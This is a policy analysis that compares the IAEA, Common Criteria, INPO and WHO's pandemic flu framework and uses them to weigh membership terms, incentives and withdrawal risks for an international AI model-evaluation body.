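The agency's worst failure was in Iraq, a member that appeared to be keeping the rules. Iraq's declared facilities passed inspection throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency visited regularly. Before the war, inspectors had mainly checked material that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, but each state decides whether to accept it.

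Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over AI testers because they can weigh, seal and count uranium and plutonium, and making these materials usable in a bomb takes large, conspicuous plants. A developer, by contrast, can copy a model in hours. The agency also has something that most of its members want and could not easily get alone, whereas an AI body would own no frontier models to offer.

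### Certificates that count in other countries

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. A laboratory checks the vendor's claims about its product, and a government scheme then issues a certificate. All governments in the recognition arrangement, known as the CCRA, accept these certificates, but only some issue them. The rest are called certificate-consuming participants.

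Vendors gain because one evaluation gives them access to many markets. The commercial testing laboratory atsec (2012) explained that recognition spreads the cost of an evaluation over a larger market, while a customer who wants a test outside the arrangement must pay the full cost. The laboratory earned money from such tests, but its reasoning is sound for any product sold in several countries.

Governments that only accept certificates give up the power to decide whether a product passes. In return, they can buy tested products without supervising laboratories or employing people to check their work. Announcements in Common Criteria's *News and Events* show that several countries have switched between only accepting certificates and also issuing them.

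| Country | Changes of role |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Left in 2015, returned in 2016 to accept certificates, began issuing them in 2019 |
| Qatar | Joined in 2016 to accept certificates, began issuing them in 2023 |
| Poland | Joined in 2018 to accept certificates, began issuing them in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Stopped issuing certificates in 2019, still accepts them |
| New Zealand | Stopped issuing certificates in 2021, still accepts them |

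Singapore left because it could not give the work the staff and money it thought necessary. Accepting other countries' certificates was a first step towards issuing their own for Singapore, Qatar and Poland, and it let Britain and New Zealand cut their costs without leaving. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, also wanted a status that better matched its share of the work.

Membership grew from 26 governments in 2014 to 36 in August 2025. The five that joined after November 2024 (Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus) all chose to accept certificates without issuing them. This suggests that the option to only accept certificates attracts governments that would not take on the work of issuing them, although it doesn't show how much the new members use the certificates.

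While membership was growing, the governments narrowed the range of certificates they recognised. Under the old rules, they accepted certificates at the first four of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. These levels describe how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product, not how secure it is. Vendors also had much freedom to choose which claims a laboratory checked, so two firewalls with the same level could have passed quite different tests.

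In 2012 the CCRA's participants decided that they needed common requirements for each type of product. Until then, according to the CCRA's *Vision statement* (2012), they had mostly worked on the standard itself and on applying it consistently. They now wanted governments, vendors and laboratories to write the requirements together, so that several countries could use them when buying products.

The revised arrangement took effect in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, the German government's cybersecurity office, participants recognise a certificate if the product meets one of the jointly written sets of requirements. For other products, they recognise only the two lowest testing levels, plus a check on how the vendor repairs flaws. After a three-year transition, a product tested at level 4 against its vendor's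 own claims was no longer fully recognised.

The reform's stated aim was to make products more secure without raising their price or delaying their sale. Participants also wanted comparable results that another laboratory could reproduce. Before the reform, vendors sometimes had to certify a product several times against similar but not identical national requirements. Each of the first groups that wrote the joint requirements included about ten countries and ten to twenty vendors.

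A smaller group of European governments still recognize one another's results from more demanding tests, especially of smart cards, under a separate agreement. They work together closely and can check one another's schemes, which would be much harder among 36 countries.

The participants also limited how long a certificate lasts. Since June 2019, Common Criteria has moved certificates to an archive after five years unless the vendor has extended them, so vendors have to return periodically to stay on the current list.

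Britain's decision to stop issuing certificates shows the arrangement's main weakness, which is that recognition made the tests cheaper but could not make them more useful. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that tests of individual products were becoming less relevant to overall security, and that British developers and customers showed little demand for them. A certificate records how one version of a product performed in a laboratory, but an attacker may exploit the way a customer has installed it or a flaw that nobody knew of when it was tested.

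The same weakness would be worse in AI. A vendor tells the laboratory what its firewall should do, and the laboratory checks whether it does. AI testers also look for abilities the developer never intended and may not know about. A five-year certificate would make little sense for a model that its developer may update within weeks.

### Power plants that review one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other nuclear power companies realised that one more accident at the country's worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the industry's executives had come to see themselves that way.

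The companies are also financially tied to one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors share the rest, up to a limit of about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten well-run reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it an interest in how other companies run theirs.

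About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The company lets outsiders see its mistakes and in return gets advice from people who do the same job elsewhere. The visitors also take home ideas for their own plants.

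INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public. Staff can speak more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a company has less reason to hide a problem. Secrecy could also make it easy to ignore a bad rating, so INPO told the other companies about it. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which the institute's president showed the chief executives how each of their companies had done. An executive with a poor rating had to face others who might one day have to pay for an accident at his company.

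A poor INPO rating is expensive as well as embarrassing, because the companies' insurer uses the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the companies. It covers damage to their plants and requires its members to belong to INPO. Federal rules require every operator to carry more than $1 billion of this insurance, so a company that left INPO would struggle to keep its plants running.

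Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants became more reliable after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and emergency shutdowns fell sharply during the 1980s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deserves some of the credit, because it tightened its own rules after the accident. Rees thought INPO owed much of its influence to the NRC, because a company that ignored its peers knew the NRC could close its plant.

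At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure was not enough. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the plant's managers did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that senior management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon stepped down. By Rees's account, INPO had diagnosed the problem correctly but could not make the company act until the NRC stepped in.

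INPO can also miss a danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. INPO teams and NRC inspectors had visited the plant during the several years in which the damage built up.

INPO's later history is some evidence that such a scheme can survive competition. When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies that competed little for customers. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The new owners stayed in INPO, as their insurance required. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors that changed hands with others and found no evidence that safety got worse, and on some measures it improved.

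In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies set up an institute similar to INPO, in addition to stronger government regulation. It also warned that oil companies compete more directly and guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do.

AI developers are closer to the oil companies than to the nuclear companies. A bad accident could bring harsh new laws for all of them, but it could also send one developer's customers to another. Suppose a rival's accident costs a developer 2 units of profit through stricter rules and brings it 3 through new business. The developer gains 1 overall, so it has no selfish reason to help the rival avoid the accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, neighbouring nuclear companies had no such gain to offset their losses. Developers also have no shared insurer or compulsory insurance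 pool of the kind that makes nuclear companies pay for one another's failures.

### Viruses in return for vaccines

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's laboratories. The virus was killing people there, and scientists abroad needed the samples to follow its evolution and prepare vaccines. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries were giving away viruses and would be unable to afford the vaccines companies made from them.

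After four years of negotiating a solution, WHO's members unanimously adopted the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* in May 2011. Under the Framework, countries use WHO's network of laboratories to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use the network to develop vaccines, drugs or tests give something back in two ways.

The companies pay WHO a yearly contribution, which now totals $28 million. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the money helps countries prepare for a flu pandemic, pays for the response when one comes, and covers the cost of running the scheme. Until 2017, WHO set aside 30% for the response, or $8.4 million in a year when companies paid the full $28 million. Negotiators set the total at half the running cost of the laboratory network, so the companies pay for part of a service they use.

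Companies also sign contracts with WHO before a pandemic starts. WHO's *Influenza* explains that these give the organisation access to a set percentage of a company's pandemic vaccines, antiviral drugs or tests as they come off the production line. Rich governments will want to buy the whole supply during a pandemic, so a promise signed beforehand is more likely to be kept than one WHO tries to negotiate at the time.

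Vaccine makers began paying before WHO had worked out each company's share. The trade association IFPMA reported that several of them together paid more than $14 million for 2012. IFPMA speaks for the industry, but the payment is good evidence that companies valued the network. WHO still collects the contribution, and its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III* sets out how to spend it until 2030.

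The funding has continued, but the promise of vaccines is untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. Nobody knows whether companies will deliver on time or whether their governments will let the vaccines leave the country. The framework also covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, there was no comparable agreement for coronaviruses, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

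Technology has also weakened the exchange. In 2011 a company generally needed a physical sample of a virus and had to accept WHO's terms to get one. Scientists can now design some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which a laboratory can post online. A company that works from the sequence may never need to sign a contract for the sample.

#### The unfinished agreement on other pathogens

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. They left the rules for sharing to an annex that they have not yet finished. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that during a pandemic, participating companies would give WHO rapid access to about 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, which WHO would distribute according to risk and need.

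Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The Canadian outlet is hostile to the agreement, but its account of the timetable fits WHO's own. The article also reports that companies would donate at least half of the 20% and sell the rest at affordable prices, and that the annex still has to define which companies are covered. After another round of talks in Geneva ended on 13 November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready.

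The dispute is much the same as the one Indonesia began. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that the African Group wants states or regions to keep control of their samples and data. To get access, a manufacturer would have to sign one agreement with the country or a regional hub, and it would have to sign another with WHO on sharing the benefits. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they didn't want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

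Even the annex's basic terms are still undecided. Ramakrishnan (2026) describes talks in September about which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases could take part. The account, *WHO*, was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. One question was whether to exclude flu, which already has its own framework. Delegates said that their positions were moving closer but that they saw no reason to rush.

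Flu negotiators in 2011 had an easier task because they were dealing with one kind of virus, a laboratory network that had existed for decades, and a small group of companies that already used it. The wider agreement has to cover diseases nobody has seen yet and companies that don't know whether they will ever need a sample. It also has to work without the United States, which says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026.

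Indonesia had the viruses that foreign companies needed, so it could stop sharing them until it got better terms. In AI evaluation, most governments are in the weaker position because they have nothing that a frontier developer needs as badly.

### What members would lose by leaving

All of these institutions offer a continuing benefit, as the honesty condition requires, but the benefits differ greatly in value and in how easily the other members could withhold them.

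| Institution | Benefit that recurs | Could others withhold it? | Who could leave cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Technical projects and training | Yes, and the board has done so | Rich states that need no help, though their treaty duties would remain |
| CCRA | Acceptance of newly certified products abroad | Yes, for certificates that the departing country issues | Governments that only accept certificates |
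| INPO | Plant reviews and access to insurance | Yes, through the insurer | No company that still operates a plant |
| PIP Framework | New virus samples for companies, money for poorer countries | Partly, because companies can use published genetic sequences | Companies that can work without samples, and countries with their own vaccine makers |

INPO has the best record of keeping its members, and it demands a lot of them. Its reviews are valuable, but a company that left could buy advice elsewhere more easily than it could replace the insurance tied to membership. The government requires that insurance, and a separate institution with a financial stake in safety provides it. Rees's evidence suggests that pride and shame also mattered, but they did not work at Peach Bottom, where managers were willing to accept a bad rating.

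In the CCRA, by contrast, governments that only accept certificates stay mainly because membership demands so little of them. They could leave and still buy the same products, since the list of certified products is public. This works for an arrangement in which they only have to trust other people's tests, but it would be a poor foundation for one in which they had to reveal secrets. The pattern fits Downs and colleagues' argument that shallow commitments are easy to keep.

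The members that the others most need often lose the least by leaving. A rich state gets little technical help from the IAEA, and the United States could leave WHO and still buy vaccines from its own companies. North Korea, by contrast, had too little to gain from staying. The institutions had a stronger hold over companies than over governments, because an insurer or a foreign customer could quickly penalize a company, while no insurer could do that to a government.

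These comparisons rest on only four institutions, all of which survived. Others may have offered yearly benefits and collapsed anyway. Several forces also kept members in at the same time. INPO, for example, had shared liability, compulsory insurance, peer pressure and a powerful regulator, and nobody can test whether three of these would have been enough without the fourth.

The timing of a benefit also affects how much members can rely on it. An INPO member gets its review and its insurance in ordinary years, so it soon learns whether the institute delivers what it promised. Poorer countries in the PIP Framework receive some money each year, but the vaccines Indonesia protested over will come only in a pandemic, when every government with a vaccine factory will be under pressure to keep the output at home. Early warnings about dangerous AI models are more like the vaccines than the insurance.

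## Which terms of membership would keep both firms and states in?

An evaluation body that can only give advice is easy to join. A developer can submit a model, ignore the findings and still tell customers that an international body tested it. A body that could delay a release would have more effect, but the leading American developers and their government might refuse to join, leaving it with few frontier models to test. Founders can ease this dilemma through the terms of membership, although a term that attracts one member often deters another.

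### The main choices

A small group of allies can agree quickly, but countries outside it have little reason to respect its decisions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates the signatories of the Seoul Declaration high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group open to all countries gets the opposite ratings, and the signatories plus China rate medium on speed and legitimacy. The paper therefore suggests that the signatories work on safety thresholds, the group with China on incident response plans, and the open group on methods for interpreting how models work. Admitting more countries makes a body more attractive to China and developing countries, but less attractive to the United States and its developers, who must trust more governments.

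Founders must also decide what to require of applicants. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), Western-led institutions tend to admit states that share certain values, while China's proposed organisation would require only sovereignty. A testing body could instead admit any government that contributes work and passes a security inspection. Singapore and Britain would then qualify on the same grounds, and China could apply.

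Governments without frontier developers would gain most from seeing every result. But Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warn that companies may be less willing to let a national institute test their models if they know it will share the results more widely. Suppose a full report is worth 10 to a foreign government and a summary 6. If developers would submit four models under full sharing but eight under summary-only sharing, the government would gain 40 from the full reports and 48 from the summaries.

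Charging developers fees spares governments the expense of evaluation but weakens evaluators' independence. Public funding only partly restores that independence, because companies still set the terms of evaluators' access, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that publicly funded testing also needs legal protection from the companies being evaluated.

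How governments split the cost affects who joins. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the Network's ten members split the cost of an equally large body evenly, each would pay £6.6 million, which is trivial for the United States but a serious expense for Kenya. CERN, the European physics laboratory, bases contributions on GDP but gives each member state one vote. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger contributors have sometimes sought more influence and have mostly failed. Under the same formula, the United States would pay nearly half the Network's budget for one vote in ten, so American officials would probably want a cap on their share.

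Mutual recognition saves developers money but makes each government depend on the others' testers. If developers can choose where to take a test, they will favour the most lenient country. Members also have to agree on what recognition covers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that AISI has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Members could accept that a test was sound and still decide for themselves whether to allow the model on sale. They would also need a way to settle disputes about bad tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries, gives its top grade for cross-border arrangements only where recognition comes with dispute resolution and enforcement.

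If commitments take effect on signature, governments can start training testers immediately, but the first developer to sign exposes its models to testing while its rivals wait. Requiring a minimum number of signatories before commitments take effect protects that developer. However, it also lets the last signatory needed to reach the minimum demand better terms, and the body may never start if too few sign.

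Easy withdrawal reassures developers and the US government, which don't want commitments they can't escape, but it hurts governments that have hired staff and changed their laws to suit the body. A notice period would give those governments time to adjust. Secrecy rules would have to bind members after they left.

### A consortium of developers and evaluators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a consortium whose members would include both developers and independent evaluators. They feared that developers would choose lenient evaluators, so under their proposal the consortium could assign evaluators instead.

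A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. If the model was large enough to count as frontier AI, evaluators would probe it repeatedly during training. Each evaluator would specialise in certain risks, charge a price set by the consortium, and recommend approving or rejecting the model. If an evaluator found an unexpected danger, the consortium would alert other evaluators and developers, coordinate a response and update its standards. Developers might be only passive members, with no part in decisions or in writing standards, because of their conflict of interest.

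Under this bargain, developers would give up their choice of evaluator in return for early warning of dangers found in other companies' models. Evaluators could reject a model with less fear of losing work. The paper also considers hiding the evaluators' identities from developers, but argues that this would probably not work in such a small field.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that evaluation groups and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety. Meanwhile, developers have found other ways to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint pilot evaluation in 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). They and Google are now planning a standards authority that the three companies would run themselves. The consortium's founders would have to persuade these companies to accept a weaker position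 than they would have in their own authority.

### Certificates for whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI met international standards and whether the government enforced those rules. Certified countries would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified ones and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. A government would give up some freedom to regulate lightly, and in return its companies would keep their access to other members' markets. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme.

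Trade bans are hard to sustain because each country would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a remedy in which a country would have to write the bans into its own law before the organisation certified it. The bans would then apply automatically, and countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. A country that repealed its law alone would risk losing its certificate and facing the other countries' bans.

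The plan depends on governments having national rules that an outside body can compare. The EU now has such rules for general-purpose models and can enforce them, but in the United States federal testing is voluntary, and the Carolina Principles discourage new AI regulators. If the US failed certification, members would have to ban American AI that their own hospitals and banks rely on. A Japanese carmaker might also lose European customers for cars whose software includes an American model.

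The rules could also cover many companies whose models are far less advanced than those at the frontier. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager's report suggests covering models that took more than 10²⁴ calculations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the report's suggested threshold.

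### An agency backed by a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an agency that would monitor developers and their data centres, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear sites, and would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. To give countries a reason to accept monitoring, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would export the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules.

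Access to high-end chips would be a good incentive for countries to stay in the agreement because chips soon become outdated. A country that bought a large stock and then left would fall behind when better chips appeared. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, which would leave most of the trade alone.

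Part of Belfield's plan has happened. Belfield expected national institutes to test the next generation of models, and AISI tested GPT-5's safeguards in 2025. The Network was then meant to build ways to share data and test together, but its published exercises haven't given members early warning about unreleased models. Belfield also expected more national rules based on computing power. President Biden had introduced one such reporting rule by executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

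A government has less reason to join the agency if it can buy American chips without joining. Belfield expected American export controls on chips to keep getting stricter, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. In December it announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 there, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department moved such exports to case-by-case review. The department tightened controls again in November 2026. In July 2025 Trump also created the American AI Exports Program to promote "full-stack AI export packages", according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*.

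Washington could use the programme to recruit members by requiring buyers to take part in joint testing, but that might drive some buyers away. IFP, an American think tank, says that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need ever more computing power. If developers learned to build dangerous models with far fewer chips, or to train them across many small sites, withholding chips would be much less effective.

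### A Network with tiers

Adan, Guest and Araujo, whose paper the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published before the Network's first meeting, proposed three kinds of membership.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they receive | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with established testing institutes | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Work on all activities, help with running the Network, strong cybersecurity |
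| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | A place in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote | Work and information |
| Observer | Other countries, companies, universities, international organisations | A place in particular projects | Expert advice |

Companies might have to comply with their existing voluntary safety commitments to become observers. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese research institutions could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the best-developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating places for one to three others. Members could fund the Network voluntarily at first and later pay according to a formula.

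The paper advised against asking companies to give the whole Network early access to models. Some members might leak what they learned, and both companies and the leading institutes would probably prefer separate deals. Companies also cooperate with the American and British governments partly because those governments can pressure them, which the Network can't do. The White House's power to interrupt AISI's access in 2026 supports this last argument.

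The assumption that the United States would help to lead now looks weaker. Adan and colleagues' 2026 study found that the United States did not take part in the third joint exercise, and found no published exercise since. Britain coordinates the Network but can't make up for the absence of American models.

### Who would refuse?

The table lists the predicted responses of three actors, based on their interests and recent behaviour. None of them has announced a position on these proposals.

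| Proposal | Leading US developer | US government | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Refuses to give up its vote and its choice of evaluator | Allows it if foreign evaluators can't see sensitive models | Joins if the fees are low |
| Certification of countries | Accepts if the United States qualifies | Refuses to let a foreign body judge its laws | Joins if the EU does, unless it can't afford a suitable regulator |
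| Agency with a chip agreement | Resists inspections of its data centres | Refuses to share control of chip exports | Joins if it needs many advanced chips |
| Tiers | Accepts, since it gives up little | Accepts, but may keep its best evidence to itself | Joins as a core member, may refuse a lower tier |

A developer might join the consortium if it could reject one evaluator from a list of three and the consortium then chose between the other two. It would have a stronger reason to join if insurers or government buyers accepted only tests by evaluators the consortium had assigned. Fixed prices and coordinated responses would need an exemption from US antitrust law.

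The US government might accept certification if the organisation checked only whether each frontier model received a competent independent test before release. CAISI could then satisfy the standard without Congress copying another country's law. For a poorer middle power, the main obstacle is the cost of a regulator. Several countries could share a regulator, much as Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest that regional institutes could represent many countries in the Network.

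The chip agreement is harder to fix. Washington would be more likely to sign if it could still veto any sale, but then the United Arab Emirates might accept inspections and still receive no chips. Guaranteeing a minimum supply to countries that pass inspection would make the offer credible, but the United States would give up some control over sales. The Netherlands and Japan could press for this guarantee because American chip companies need their equipment. Kenya buys too few advanced chips for the guarantee to matter much, so it would need something else, such as free computing time.

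Developers might accept data-centre inspections if inspectors saw very little. Belfield suggests inspectors could check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Fear of losing trade secrets can still defeat such a plan. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason.

Membership tiers might offend a country that is already a member. Kenya, whose staff designed tasks for the third joint exercise, could lose status if the other members classed it as an associate. Members could avoid this by taking different roles in different projects. For example, Kenya could lead testing in Kiswahili while Britain led testing for biological weapons risks.

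### Can authority grow by steps?

Tiered membership is the only one of the four options that none of these actors would clearly refuse, but it also gives the Network the least authority. Belfield suggests starting small, as the IAEA did. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not agree on a model for wider inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

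However, a developer that expects such steps to give the body power over releases may refuse even to share methods. The body could reassure it by letting each member refuse any new step and keep the benefits of earlier ones. Each step would then have to be worth its own cost. The yearly values below are invented.

| Step | Extra benefit | Extra cost | What a member would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
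| Shared methods | 2 | 1 | Training and a say in future tests |
| Summary findings | 4 | 3 | Warnings about new models |
| Recognised tests | 3 | 2 | Acceptance of its companies' tests abroad |
| Power to delay releases | 5 | 6 | Assurance that rivals will wait too |

The steps up to recognised tests give a member benefits of 9 and burdens of 6, for a net gain of 3. Adding the power to delay releases lowers the gain to 2, so a member free to choose would stop before that step. If refusing it meant leaving the body, the member would accept, because a gain of 2 is better than none. But if the burden of delays for the United States were 10 instead of 6, its net gain would fall to −2, and it would leave along with its developers. An all-or-nothing rule therefore works only while the most important members still gain from the whole package.

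Founders could make the last step less threatening by agreeing in advance what would trigger it. For example, members might wait until two institutes that tested the same models separately had reached the same conclusion nine times out of ten. The power granted at that step could also expire after three years unless members renewed it. This would reassure Washington, but governments that relied on the power would be less sure of keeping it.

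There may be less time to build up an institution's authority over AI than there was with nuclear power. Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so thirteen years would bring between 6 and 13 generations. Scholefield and colleagues propose granting far more authority at the start, through a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause development when the risks were unacceptable. This would avoid the gradual buildup, but the United States would have to accept the pause power, which it has most reason to refuse, from the outset.

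Even an advisory body can make its approval harder to misuse. It could publish which models it tested, how many days it had to test them, what it did not see and which developers refused access. It could also let developers cite a test in advertising only if they include this statement. AISI's director did something similar when he told a parliamentary committee that his institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. Such publicity would embarrass a developer but would not stop a launch.

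### A worked membership package

A body could combine several of these ideas in the following terms:

1. Developers submit each new frontier model 30 days before release. The host state's institute leads the test, and testers from two other members work in its offices.
2. The developer and the host state receive the full results. All members receive a summary of the dangers found, the systems that need protection and the limits of the test.
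3. Every member accepts the common test. Members that require testing by law may add a short national part.
4. Members share methods from the start. The other terms take effect once developers with 60% of frontier capability are covered and their host states have agreed in writing.
5. Test results lapse after a year, or sooner if the developer makes an important change to the model.
6. A member can leave with a year's notice. Tests already under way continue, and secrecy rules still apply after it leaves.

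The 60% rule measures capability because a count of companies could let the agreement take effect without OpenAI or Anthropic. If there were ten frontier developers, six of the weaker ones would be enough to bring it into force.

Summaries are worth less to a middle power than full results, but they also cost less to protect. If receiving only summaries lowers v1 in the participation model from 10 to 7 and the cost from 6 to 5, joining is worthwhile once coverage reaches 43%. At 60% coverage, membership is worth 2 + 7 × 0.6 = 6.2, which exceeds the cost by 1.2.

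Whether a developer joins depends on how many member countries require tests. At the earlier figures of $1 million a test, with a fifth of the work kept national, four separate tests would cost $4 million. One common test with four national parts would cost $1.6 million, saving the developer $2.4 million. If early access costs it $2 million a year in staff time and delay, it gains $0.4 million by joining. If only three countries required tests, joining would save $1.6 million on testing, which is less than early access costs, so the developer would stay out.

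Suppose the US government's cost of joining falls from 6 to 4 because it would keep the full results of tests on American models. If American developers have 75% of frontier capability and the other signatories cover another 10%, the government learns only about that 10% by joining. Membership is then worth 2 + 7 × 0.1 = 2.7, which is less than the cost. If recognition abroad saves American companies the equivalent of 2, the total rises to 4.7, which exceeds the cost.

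Both answers therefore depend on other countries making tests compulsory. Four large markets could pass laws that accept the package's common test and take effect on the same day as the package. The EU is best placed to go first because it can already demand evaluations. Washington might respond with trade threats instead of joining, but it would be harder to threaten four markets than one.

These terms might persuade a developer to join without making it honest. Expulsion would cost it only $0.4 million a year. If the chance of detection is 50% and the developer values each year at 80% of the one before, the honesty condition holds only when it would gain less than 0.5 × 4 × $0.4 million = $0.8 million by hiding a result. A company with annual sales of $10 billion takes in that much in about 40 minutes, so it could easily gain more by hiding a dangerous ability before a launch.

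The four governments could raise the limit by barring an expelled developer from their markets. If the developer earned $100 million a year in profit there, the limit would rise to about $200 million. The international body wouldn't need the power to block a release, because each government would act under its own law. American officials might still object that foreign governments were using the body to control American companies.

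If the United States left, coverage would fall from 85% to 10%, and membership would no longer be worthwhile for anyone else. The agreement should therefore pause testing and return to shared methods whenever coverage stays below 60% for a year, so that members keep their staff and can resume testing later. A host state might also remain a member but quietly ask its companies to withhold models. Written consent would make this easier to prove, and the other members could suspend recognition of tests on that country's models. If the host were the United States, American developers would then have a commercial reason to press Washington to restore access.
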